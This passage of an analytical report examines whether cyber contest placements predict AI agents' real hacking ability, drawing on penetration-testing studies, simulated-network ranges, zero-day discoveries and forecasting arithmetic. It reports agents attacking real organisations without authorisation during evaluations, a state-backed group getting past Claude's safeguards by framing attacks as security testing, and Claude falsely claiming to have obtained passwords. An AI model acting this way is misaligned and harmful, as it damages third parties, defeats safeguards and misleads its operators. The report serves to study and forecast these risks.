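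Without a flag, an attacker also has to work out which apparent successes are real. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 machines are open to attack, and an agent identifies nine of them but also wrongly reports 2% of the others, or about 20 machines. Only nine of its 29 reported successes are real. A contest site would reject the other 20 immediately, but a real attacker might spend days on them or build the next step on access that doesn't exist.

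An attacker also needs a purpose and a way to achieve it. A thief has to recognise which of thousands of files are valuable, and an extortionist has to know what the victim can't work without. Both tasks require understanding the organisation, which contest organisers have no reason to test.

### ARTEMIS and ten professionals on a live network

Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) included some of these conditions in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*. They had AI agents and ten security professionals search for flaws in the computer science network of a large research university, which had about 8,000 machines in 12 sections, seven of them open to the internet. Nobody had planted any flaws, and the entrants chose their own targets.

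The professionals each received a flat $2,000, and the researchers asked them to work at least ten hours. Most held professional certifications, and four had found critical flaws in software with at least 500,000 users. People and agents used the same type of machine and had student-level access to the network. The rules prohibited phishing and destructive actions.

The researchers also built their own agent, ARTEMIS. A supervising model divides the work among sub-agents, writes specialised instructions for each and keeps notes so the work can continue over many hours. A separate module tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it. One version used only OpenAI's GPT-5, and the other combined several models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Both ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten hours counted.

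Each valid finding earned points for how hard the flaw was to discover and how hard it was to exploit, each rated on a ten-point scale, plus a severity bonus from 1 for an informational finding to 8 for a critical one. An entrant who confirmed a flaw but didn't exploit it earned no exploitation points and was penalized a fifth of their value. A critical flaw rated 3 for discovery and 3 for exploitation was worth 14 points if exploited and 10.4 if only confirmed.

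| Place | Entrant | Valid findings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | Professional | 13 of 13 | 111.4 |
| 2nd | ARTEMIS, several models | 9 of 11 (82%) | 95.2 |
| 3rd–6th | Four professionals | 35 of 35 | 90.0 to 65.0 |
| 7th | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 6 of 11 (55%) | 53.2 |
| 8th–10th | Three professionals | 15 of 16 | 53.0 to 39.0 |
| 11th | Codex, GPT-5 | 4 of 7 (57%) | 38.6 |
| 12th–13th | Two professionals | 6 of 7 | 26.4 and 25.4 |
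| 14th | CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 of 7 (57%) | 23.6 |
| 15th | CyAgent, GPT-5 | 4 of 5 (80%) | 19.4 |

Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, and CyAgent is a research harness for security tasks. Three other agents found nothing, because Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task and Incalmo stalled while surveying the network. ARTEMIS ran on the same models as the two that refused, so the difference evidently came from its harness and instructions.

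ARTEMIS's second place doesn't depend much on how the researchers weighted the scores. The same version would have come second on severity alone, and third on either technical difficulty or the number of valid findings. The winner also had a head start, because they investigated the public part of the network before receiving a machine. However, ARTEMIS was much less accurate than the professionals, who submitted 71 reports, 69 of them valid.

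### Where the agents failed

ARTEMIS had trouble with software that requires a screen and mouse. Eight of the ten professionals found that they could take control of a Windows machine through a remote-access device with a graphical web page. ARTEMIS found the device, reported minor faults in its settings and moved on. The best professionals were more likely to use one flaw to get further into the network, while ARTEMIS tended to submit a finding immediately and look for another.

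Some of its false reports came from misreading signs of success. It claimed to have logged in with a default password because the server replied "200 OK", a standard code for a successful request. The server had only sent it back to the login page. Anyone looking at the screen would have seen the login fail, and a contest site would have rejected the claim because it came without a flag.

Working through text commands sometimes helped ARTEMIS. One old server's outdated page would not load in the professionals' browsers, so none of them broke in, but both versions of ARTEMIS got in from the command line. ARTEMIS could also start a sub-agent to investigate something promising as soon as it noticed it, whereas the professional who came third noted a vulnerable directory server and never went back to it.

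To learn why ARTEMIS missed some flaws, the researchers gave the GPT-5 version hints about four of them. It found each one at least once, which suggests that its main difficulty was recognising where to look, rather than carrying out the attack. The evidence is thin because ARTEMIS had only one attempt at each level of hint. It found the database flaw only with the most detailed hint. Contests reduce the difficulty of finding a flaw by telling entrants where it is.

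The study also shows that two systems with similar CTF scores can perform very differently on a live network. On Cybench, the collection of stored CTF challenges, GPT-5 solved 48.6% with ARTEMIS and 45.9% with CyAgent, a gap that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. On the university network, the same two systems scored 53.2 and 19.4 and finished 7th and 15th. CyAgent stopped after just under two hours and Codex after less than 20 minutes, whereas ARTEMIS could keep working. Endurance matters much more on a network of 8,000 machines than on a short, self-contained challenge. Each system had only one live run, so this comparison can't establish how often CTF scores mislead.

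### Cost and limits of the ARTEMIS study

The headline cost comparison, $18 an hour for ARTEMIS against $60 for a professional tester, uses the version of ARTEMIS that came 7th. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, almost the same as the average American tester's wage. Lin and colleagues write that the cheaper version found a similar number of flaws, but this is true only of reports submitted. It had six valid findings, compared with nine for the more expensive version. The agents' costs cover only model fees, not the researcher who watched them throughout. Wages also understate what an employer pays for a person.

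Ten hours of work, spread over up to four days, is short for this kind of test, which usually lasts one to two weeks. The limit could have hurt either side. With more time, people might have gotten deeper into the network, and ARTEMIS could have run for more than 16 hours at a known price.

A more serious limit for judging danger is that nobody was actively defending the network. The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. ARTEMIS therefore never had to hide, so its placement is not evidence that it could have. Entrants also only had to report flaws, so the study left out the theft or damage that is an attacker's final purpose.

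With ten professionals and one run of each agent, the sample was too small for meaningful statistical tests. A second run could easily have changed the order, especially in the middle, where 0.2 points separated 7th place from 8th. The researchers also say they designed a second version of the harness after comparing an ARTEMIS run with the work of the professional who came third. If the ranked versions benefited from that comparison, they had help that no human entrant received. But the models date from 2025, and current ones would probably do better.

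### Easier targets than puzzles

A contest can also be harder than a real attack. Challenge authors try to make their challenges difficult, and they consider one a failure if everyone solves it in five minutes. The people who run an ordinary network have other priorities, and some of their machines are old, forgotten or badly configured.

The university network had many easy openings, even though the university required monthly checks for flaws and strict updating. Every professional found at least one critical flaw. In Lin and colleagues' list of findings, all but one of the critical flaws that people reported rated 3 or below out of 10 for difficulty of discovery, where 3 means simple manual searching with information available on the web. Many of these flaws were default passwords or systems that required no password, which few organisers of an expert contest would set as a challenge.

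Lin and colleagues also note that most real breaches involve stolen passwords, combinations of configuration mistakes, deceived users or outdated software. So an AI that solves nothing at PlaidCTF might still break into many real networks. Because the sixth premise fails, a placement can overstate danger, since contests leave out stealth and persistence, or understate it, since they set problems that an attacker could avoid.

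### What a live opponent changes

Attack-defence contests include an opponent, which Jeopardy contests lack. *Cybersecurity AI: Evaluating Agentic Cybersecurity in Attack/Defense CTFs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, October 2025) reports 23 such matches between AI teams. Each team had one attacking and one defending agent, all using CAI with Claude Sonnet 4. Both teams received a copy of the same vulnerable machine. In 15 minutes, a team could earn up to 300 points for capturing flags and 200 for keeping its own services running.

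Far fewer attackers succeeded at each successive step. Across the 46 team entries, 13 attackers (28.3%) got into the opposing machine, six captured the flag available to an ordinary user, and only one gained full control and captured the second flag. The time limit probably explains part of the decline, since at least one agent had found a way to gain higher privileges but captured no flag.

The defenders' results depended on what counted as success.

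| Defensive result | Share of 46 team entries |
|---|---|
| Found a flaw | 60.9% |
| Patched at least one flaw | 54.3% |
| Patched a flaw and kept services fully available | 23.9% |
| Patched a flaw, kept services available and had no intrusion | 15.2% |

Defenders often broke their services while fixing a flaw, for example by changing remote-login settings unrelated to it. These mistakes decided most of the matches that had a winner. Twelve of the 23 matches were draws. In ten of the other 11, the two teams had equal attack points, so the team that had kept its services running better won. A team could win without showing any offensive skill.

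Balassone and colleagues found that AI agents succeeded at patching significantly more often than at breaking in, but the difference was no longer significant once defenders also had to keep services available. They treat this as evidence against the claim that AI favours attackers. The data are too weak to settle that, because the 95% confidence interval for the difference between breaking in and patching without disruption runs from 14 percentage points in the defenders' favour to 22 in the attackers'. The roles also weren't equivalent, because defenders started with full control of their machine and attackers had only its address. The agents weren't fully autonomous either, since people sometimes had to redirect them.

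The study doesn't measure how much a defender reduces an attacker's success, because every match had a defender. Attackers got into eight of the 25 machines whose defenders patched something and five of the 21 whose defenders patched nothing, but this doesn't show that patching offers no protection. Some defenders may have patched too late or fixed a different flaw, and an obvious flaw is easier for both sides to find. Claude's network-defence contests don't measure the effect either, because Claude only defended in them.

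A fairer test runs the same attacker with and without a defender. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez et al., 2026) did this on simulated networks. The most effective defence cut the share of flags an AI attacker captured from 100% to zero in two scenarios, but in a separate company scenario the attacker still took over more than half as many machines as it did without a defender. Alias Robotics, which led both studies, has a commercial interest in showing that AI defenders work. Still, the size of the drop suggests that results against passive targets can greatly overstate what an agent would achieve against an active defender. They overstate much less what it would achieve against a victim with nobody watching the network.

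## Results on simulated networks and in real incidents

Cyber ranges are simulated networks built for practising or testing attacks and defence, and they provide the best available check on whether contest results predict real attacks. An agent on a range must find its own way from machine to machine, and each step depends on access it gained earlier. AISI has run a series of these tests and also scored several of the same models on CTF-style tasks, so readers can compare the results.

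### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines, divided into four sections. The agent starts inside the network without login details. It has to find flaws, steal passwords and move between machines to reach a protected database. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps and estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours.

In early 2026 AISI tested seven models on this range and a second one, and none completed either. In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first completion. Anthropic's model finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps across the ten, so the seven failed attempts must have averaged about 18. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished. Mythos Preview's lead therefore came mainly from its three completed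 attempts.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish, succeeding in two of ten attempts according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. AISI later put the figure at three of ten and reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had succeeded in six of ten. Ten attempts are too few for a precise rate, with 95% confidence intervals of about 7% to 65% for three successes and 26% to 88% for six.

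The second range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. GPT-5.5 and the first version of Mythos Preview both got stuck in the ordinary office network that leads to the control system, so we can infer little from their failures about how they would handle industrial equipment. The newer version of Mythos Preview completed the range in three of ten attempts.

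Neither range had active defenders, and agents faced no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. However, AISI stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens, when performance was still improving, so a higher limit would probably have raised the success rates.

### Zero Energy

AISI's hardest range so far, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike the earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no weak route planted by AISI for models to find, so an agent could succeed only by finding a weakness the range's builders had missed.

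AISI announced the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The times and costs in the table come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
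| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated fault ended a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The five hours in Constantin's title refer to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Like a peak rank in a contest, that figure is less informative than the typical result. The typical result is still striking, with 12 successes in 12 runs and a 95% confidence interval for the success rate that begins at about 74%. AISI acknowledges that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

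Both Astra models did what AISI calls "original and experimental security research". They formed hypotheses about the network, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its ranges before. They had no internet access or human help, and there was no intended solution for them to remember. Zero Energy therefore does better than most contests at meeting the conditions that the AI works alone and that the task is new.

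Other conditions made the attack easier than a real one. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a configuration mistake gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They still had no login details, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a foothold, so the result is weak evidence that they could have broken in from outside. The network had automated security controls, but nobody was watching it or responding. It was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, which gave the models less to search but also fewer possible ways in.

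AISI ran the tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off. This is the right choice for measuring capability, but it means the results don't show what a member of the public could do with the released model. That depends partly on how well the safeguards hold. In a test of GPT-5.5's safeguards, AISI took six hours to develop a single method that bypassed them for every malicious cyber request it tried. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI could not verify the final version.

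Developers can't enforce safeguards on open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own computers. In mid-2026 AISI found that two leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that lag holds, people will be able to run a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra without OpenAI's controls sometime in 2027.

### Whether CTF scores predicted range results

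AISI's CTF-style suite has 95 tasks at four difficulty levels. The table shows the expert-level scores reported by The Decoder alongside the results on the first two ranges.

| Model | Expert CTF tasks | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.6% | No reported completion | No reported completion |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% | 0 of 10 | No reported completion |
| Mythos Preview, first version | 68.6% | 3 of 10 | None |
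| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 | None |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | Not stated | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The CTF scores partly predicted range results. The two models that solved about 70% of the expert tasks completed a range, while the two that solved about half did not. But the scores could not separate the top two. The percentages are consistent with 21 tasks attempted five times each, which would make GPT-5.5's lead three solves out of 105. AISI's own April report gave Mythos Preview 73%, which would have put it ahead.

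The scores became less useful as they approached the maximum. Mythos Preview solved AISI's six longest tasks every time. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth after AISI removed a token limit. The two models looked equally capable on those tasks, but the newer Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones twice as often as GPT-5.5 and was the only one to finish Cooling Tower.

In a long attack, small differences in reliability at each step produce large differences in how often an agent finishes. Suppose the 32 steps of The Last Ones were equally hard and independent of one another. An agent that finished 30% of the time would succeed at each step about 96% of the time, and one that finished 60% of the time would succeed at each about 98% of the time. Detecting that gap reliably with short tasks would take thousands of attempts. Real agents can retry, and a few hard steps probably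 stop most of them, but the same effect probably still applies.

The security firm Irregular found a similar pattern with newer models. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares two of the models that AISI later ran on Zero Energy.

| Irregular's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated tasks: network attack | 94% | 100% |
| Isolated tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
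| Isolated tasks: evasion | 51% | 52% |
| CyScenarioBench: multi-stage attacks | 27% | 59% |

The two models were six percentage points apart on isolated network attacks. Astra succeeded about twice as often as Sol on multi-stage attacks, and on Zero Energy it succeeded in every completed run while Sol never did. A reader who saw only the first row would have expected similar results. The evidence is not entirely independent, because Irregular also helped build AISI's advanced CTF tasks.

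A low score on isolated tasks was therefore a fairly good sign that a model would fail on a range, but a high score could accompany very different results. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so shortcuts may have affected both measures. These comparisons all use scores on fixed tasks. A contest placement also depends on rivals and scoring rules, so it probably predicts range results less well than those scores do.

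### FrontierCyber and AgentCyberRange

Irregular's FrontierCyber tests models on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware instead of a simulated company. For each of the 226 challenges, Irregular sets a goal it can verify, such as running code on a device, but doesn't plant a flaw or define a route. The model may need to discover a new vulnerability or exploit a known one in a realistic configuration.

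| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| All challenges | 34 of 226 (15%) | 86 of 226 (38%) |

Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, and Sol's results hardly varied across the first three levels. Irregular set the levels by predicting how difficult each challenge would be, and evidently missed part of what makes a target hard for a model. Like Claude's zero at PlaidCTF, the zeros on elite challenges don't show how close either model came to solving them.

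Astra found several zero-days during these tests. One, in a widely used open-source database, let an attacker with network access to the server run commands on it. Another let an app with permission only to read text messages change or delete them on an up-to-date phone. A third allowed code to run through a common browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had switched off the sandbox, which confines code from web pages. On an ordinary computer, an attacker would have needed a second flaw to escape it.

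Irregular reports that Astra did not succeed against "fully hardened targets", but Irregular and AISI were testing different things. Zero Energy is a whole network, where one overlooked weakness may be enough, while a FrontierCyber challenge may consist of a single well-protected product. OpenAI would classify either kind of success as a "Critical" cyber capability. A model qualifies if it can build working zero-day attacks of all severities on many hardened critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from only a high-level goal. AISI considers Zero Energy evidence that the Astra models meet the second criterion, and Irregular's finding is not evidence against that.

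An academic test produced much lower success rates with an earlier model. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI systems on attacking real web applications from outside and on spreading through simulated company networks from a first foothold. The best system, GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's Codex harness, succeeded on 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the network tasks. The same model had solved 71.4% of AISI's expert CTF tasks.

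The web tasks help to explain the difference. The agent received only the application's address, so before attacking it had to find hidden pages and work out what input each one accepted. When Liu and colleagues told it which pages were vulnerable and what type of flaw each had, its success rate doubled to 33.0%. Hints also raised its rate on the network tasks to 46.3%. Finding where to attack was a large part of the problem, as it had been for ARTEMIS on the university network. But even with hints the agent failed on most tasks, so the difficulty of finding targets does not explain the whole gap. The harnesses and step limits also differed from AISI's.

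### Zero-days in widely used software

Companies have used AI to find many flaws in their own products since early 2026. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview and up to $100 million in credits to secure important software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) counted the high-severity and critical vulnerabilities that 21 notable organisations disclosed. The total was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above in May.

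Some of the increase probably reflects more spending on searches rather than a better model. Epoch AI notes that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if companies had used them as intensively. The startup AISLE claims that even small open models can recognise several of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. This claim only partly supports the point, because recognising a flaw in code that someone has already singled out is easier than finding it among millions of lines.

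Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Curl's maintainers had reportedly already used several other AI scanners, which suggests that the model matters less when others have searched the code thoroughly. Mozilla, by contrast, considered the model as good as elite security researchers, although it found no new classes of flaw. The security company Palo Alto Networks claimed that several leading models together did a year's penetration testing in under three weeks.

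People directed much of this work. Companies chose the code, paid for the search and decided which findings to fix. They could also give the model their source code and freedom to test, which outside attackers often lack. The discoveries are good evidence that AI can find flaws an attacker could use. Epoch AI found clearer progress in the next step, turning a known flaw into a working exploit. It estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend in that step.

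### Attacks in which AI did much of the work

Anthropic, which can see how people use Claude on its own service, has published the best-known malicious cases. In August 2025 it reported that a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and threaten to publish it. Claude helped to survey networks, collect passwords and break in. It also made some decisions, such as which files to take, and analysed victims' finances to suggest how much to demand. The criminal supplied the goal and the standing instructions, so the case was closer to one person working at the scale of a team than to an AI acting alone.

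In November 2025 Anthropic described a more automated espionage campaign, which it attributed to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations and succeeded against a few. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. The group had built a harness around Claude Code and got past Claude's safeguards by presenting the work as legitimate security testing.

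The 80–90% figure is a share of the work, and the remaining decisions may have mattered far more than their number suggests. A person who chooses the victim, approves the move from surveying to attacking and decides what to steal can determine the outcome in a few minutes. Claude also made things up, sometimes claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work or secrets that were public, so the operators had to check for such errors. Anthropic did not name the victims, which makes its account hard for outsiders to verify.

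Both cases involved models much weaker than those of late 2026. Neither AI needed to complete an intrusion by itself or outrank elite hackers to be useful to criminals and spies. The operations worked because of a determined operator, a suitable harness and many potential victims, which a contest placement would have predicted poorly.

### Intrusions that nobody ordered

In several incidents in 2026, agents attacked real targets during tests of their hacking ability, although their operators had asked them only to complete the test. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) cites cases at AISI, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Some involved supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software or a service that the intended target relies on. OpenAI's case affected Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Meta's model reportedly hacked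 another company.

AISI disclosed its own incident in August. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute had given agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. In a small number of runs, the agents used that access for sustained action against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was one of the models involved. AISI paused its riskiest evaluations, restricted internet access and added real-time monitoring. It had resumed most testing by October.

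No person chose the targets or approved the attacks in these cases, but people had given the agents a hacking task, supplied the tools and, in AISI's case, opened the connection to the internet. The incidents are therefore stronger evidence than the criminal cases that agents can choose and pursue a real target unaided. They are less useful for judging what a criminal could achieve, because the agents were trying to finish a test and did not need to profit from their access.

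AISI then tested whether GPT-6 Astra would behave in the same way. Language models simulated the entire environment, so no real systems were affected. AISI also switched off the filters meant to block such activity. Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. The test measures what a model tends to try, but it can't show whether the attacks would have worked, because another language model generated the targets' responses.

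### Why reported incidents are a biased sample

An incident becomes public only if someone notices it, recognises AI's part in it and decides to disclose it. Developers can look for misuse on their own services but usually can't see what people do with downloaded models. A victim may find an intruder without learning whether a person or an agent issued the commands. Clumsy attacks are easier to notice than careful ones, so the public record probably underrepresents careful attackers, who would worry defenders most.

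Selective reporting can also make AI look more successful than it is. Suppose agents attempt 200 intrusions and ten succeed, a rate of 5%. If every success becomes public but only one failure in ten does, the record will contain ten successes and 19 failures, for an apparent rate of 34%. If most successes go unnoticed instead, the record will understate the success rate. Nobody knows the total number of attempts, so we can't calculate a success rate from published cases.

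The organisations that publish these accounts have mixed incentives. A developer may want to show that it catches misuse, and a dramatic case also advertises a capable model, but reporting that its own agent broke into another company is embarrassing. Incidents during evaluations may be overrepresented because evaluators keep detailed logs, while criminals have no reason to share theirs. These biases distort estimates of how often AI attacks happen and succeed much more than estimates of what agents can do, since one well-documented intrusion is enough to show that an agent can carry out that kind of attack.

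### Performance against alert defenders

The largest gap in the evidence is how AI attackers perform against people who notice an attack and respond. In April AISI said it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response, but Zero Energy still had no security team. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted 15 hours, which would give defenders a long time to react if anything alerted them, though a run of that length might also finish overnight at a company with nobody on duty.

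Weaker or narrower tests give some reason to expect that defenders would make a difference. Some of Liu and colleagues' networks had antivirus software, decoy machines or a monitoring operator that reacted to suspicious behaviour. Agents sometimes altered their attacks to get past a machine's defences, but they also touched decoys and left warning signs. In Irregular's tests, evasion was the only category in which GPT-6 Astra barely improved on its predecessor, scoring 52% compared with 51%. In the Alias Robotics tests described earlier, AI defenders cut the number of flags an attacker captured to zero in some scenarios.

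None of this establishes how GPT-6.2 Astra would fare against active defenders. The undefended range had no penalty for setting off alarms, so the agent's noisy behaviour there may reflect the rules more than its limits. If told to stay hidden, it might work more slowly and quietly, or it might fail at steps it now completes by trial and error. AISI could test this by running the model on copies of Zero Energy with and without a professional security team, and recording whether it got in and how long it kept its access.

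Breaking in from outside also needs a separate test. In the next version of Zero Energy, AISI plans to start some runs outside the network and others from an existing foothold. It also plans to test other developers' models on the range, which would show whether they can match the Astra results.

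## How much weight a forecaster should give a placement

A forecaster often has to judge a new model before anyone has tested it on a range as demanding as Zero Energy, and a contest placement may be the only result available. The placement should change the forecaster's estimate only to the extent that a dangerous model would be more likely to achieve it than a less capable one.

### From a placement to a probability

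Statisticians express that comparison as a likelihood ratio, which here is the probability of the placement if the model has the ability in question, divided by the probability of the same placement if it doesn't. If the ratio is one, even a high placement should not change the forecast.

The calculation needs a specific ability. Suppose a forecaster wants to know whether a new model, starting from a foothold, could usually complete an attack on an undefended company network without human help. Before seeing any contest result, the forecaster puts the chance at 20%, which is the same as odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The updating rule is:

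new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The table applies the rule to two possible results, using purely illustrative probabilities.

| Result | Probability if able | Probability if not able | Likelihood ratio | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5% in an easy open contest | 0.95 | 0.60 | 1.6 | 28% |
| Unaided win in an elite final | 0.50 | 0.05 | 10 | 71% |

The easy contest raises the odds that the model has the ability from 0.25 to about 0.4, a probability of 28%. The change is small because a model without the ability would also finish in the top 5% more often than not. The elite win raises the odds to 2.5, or 71%. It is strong evidence because a less able model would hardly ever win, even though an able one wins only half the time.

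Most of that second increase depends on the model having won without help. If expert help raised the less able model's chance of winning to 25% and left the more able model's at 50%, the ratio between those chances would fall to two and the new estimate would be only 33%.

The hardest number to estimate is usually the probability that a model without the ability would place just as high. Organisers could measure it by entering an older model that has already failed on a cyber range, with the same harness as the new one. If the older model also finishes in the top 5%, the placement is poor evidence of the ability. Forecasters can also ask experts. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) did this for nine models of how AI could increase cyber risk, using a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates, see one another's answers and revise their own. It also tried language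 models as simulated experts, because critics say expert studies are hard to scale. It describes its results as tentative.

### Several placements by one model

A forecaster who sees three top-5% finishes can apply the ratio three times only if the results are independent once we know whether the model has the ability. Doing so would multiply the odds by about four and raise the estimate from 20% to 50%. Results from the same model and harness on similar challenges are not independent, because a model that is good at puzzles and bad at intrusions will do well at one easy contest after another.

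In the extreme case, each model either always finishes in the top 5% of such contests or never does, and those that always do include 60% of the models without the ability and 95% of the models with it. The first finish then raises the estimate to 28%. The second and third add nothing, because any model that managed the first was certain to repeat it. For real contests, the estimate falls between 28% and 50%, and it should be closer to 28% the more alike the contests are.

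A forecaster learns most from another contest when it tests something different. Palisade's version of Claude Code and CAI looked equally good in AI vs. Humans, and a difference between them appeared only on the remote machines in Cyber Apocalypse.

Selective reporting weakens the evidence further. Suppose a company enters five easy contests and announces only its best finish. If the results varied independently, a model without the ability would have about a 99% chance of at least one top-5% finish, so the announcement would barely change the forecaster's 20% estimate.

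### Successes and failures

If a model solves a challenge by a genuine attack, it can do that task with that harness. A failure has more possible explanations, including a missing tool, a small budget or bad instructions. Several teams have substantially raised a low score without a new model.

| Test | Earlier result | Later result | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's buffer-overflow tasks | 5% | 100% | Google's Project Zero modified the agent |
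| Meta's advanced memory-corruption tasks | 24% | 76% | Project Zero modified the agent |
| InterCode-CTF with GPT-4o | 40% | 92% | Palisade spent five weeks on elicitation |
| GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon | 3.1 hours | 10.5 hours | Lyptus Research allowed ten million tokens instead of two million |

The first three cases come from Petrov and Volkov. In a buffer overflow, an attacker sends a program more data than it has reserved space for, so the excess overwrites neighbouring memory. Exploiting this is a basic skill for breaking into software, and anyone who had treated Meta's 5% as a limit on it would have been wrong. The Lyptus result, which The Decoder reports, required a larger budget but no new harness.

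In these cases, somebody tried to raise a score and succeeded, so they don't show how often a low score is accurate. Petrov and Volkov also worked on the InterCode-CTF improvement themselves and use it to argue for more effort on elicitation. But a forecaster only needs to accept that such failures of elicitation are fairly common.

Weak elicitation makes a poor finish less informative but doesn't make a good finish any less so. In the illustrative numbers for the easy contest, if every harness worked properly, a finish outside the top 5% would cut the estimate from 20% to 3%, because an able model would miss the top 5% only one time in 20. If a faulty harness instead ruled out a top-5% finish in three entries out of ten, whatever the model's ability, a poor finish would cut the estimate only to 13%. A good finish would still raise it to 28%, because the fault reduces the chance of a top-5%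 finish by the same proportion whether or not the model is able.

A success can still mislead if the model did not earn it. Sperisen and colleagues observed shortcuts to the flag, as well as one model exploiting progress that another model had already made on the same target.

Failures also go out of date. Participants in RAND's earlier study got no statistically significant benefit from 2025 chatbots, but agents solved the same challenges within a year. An old failure may no longer apply even to a model with the same name, since a newer version of Mythos Preview completed a range on which the earlier version had failed. A failure is much more convincing when several teams have recently tried hard, with large budgets and different harnesses.

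### What a forecaster could have predicted in spring 2025

In spring 2025, a forecaster could have seen AI agents finish in the top 5% of open contests while Claude solved nothing at PlaidCTF or in the DEF CON qualifier. A year later, Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. We can therefore use the contests to test forecasts based on placements.

The placements alone supported no confident prediction. The top-5% finishes were the weak kind of evidence in the example above. Hard problems soon came within reach, though the zeros might have suggested they wouldn't. AISI reports that no model could complete any of its expert-level CTF tasks before April 2025, and that Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time a year later.

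A forecaster who looked at the rate of improvement would have done better. METR had already estimated that the length of software tasks AI could complete was doubling about every seven months. In May 2025, Petrov and Volkov put the time horizon for hacking challenges at about 78 minutes. In July, Peters estimated that the horizon for security tasks was doubling faster, about every five months, but put its length much lower, at six minutes.

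Peters's study gives the formula behind such estimates, which comes from the theory of exam design:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − β)))

Here θ is the model's ability and β is the task's difficulty. The method uses the logarithm of the time a person needs as a proxy for β. The number a sets how sharply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. If a is 1 and the logarithm is natural, the odds of success are the model's time horizon divided by the length of the task. On The Last Ones, which would take an expert about 20 hours, a model with a one-hour horizon would have odds of 1 to 20, or a probability of about 5%.

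The next table uses that simplification to predict results on The Last Ones in April 2026. The last column assumes that attempts are independent.

| Starting horizon | Doubling time | Predicted success per attempt | Chance of at least one success in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78 minutes, March 2025 | No growth | 6% | 47% |
| 78 minutes, March 2025 | 7 months | 19% | 88% |
| 78 minutes, March 2025 | 5 months | 28% | 96% |
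| 6 minutes, June 2025 | 5 months | 2% | 18% |

Mythos Preview's actual rate was 30%, and the newer version's was 60%. The close match in the third row is partly luck. That row combines one study's starting point with another's doubling time, ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely, and a chain of attacks on a network differs from one long puzzle. The differences between the rows are more useful. Adding growth to the 78-minute estimate raised the prediction from 6% to between 19% and 28%, but starting from six minutes gave a prediction of only 2%, even with fast growth.

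The rate of change was therefore more informative than the contest ranks, but a forecaster also needed a good measure of the starting level. Petrov and Volkov took theirs from recorded solve times, not from any agent's rank. Given the spread in the last column, a forecaster could reasonably have put the chance that some model would complete such a range within a year at about 50%, but the zeros did not justify a confident "no".

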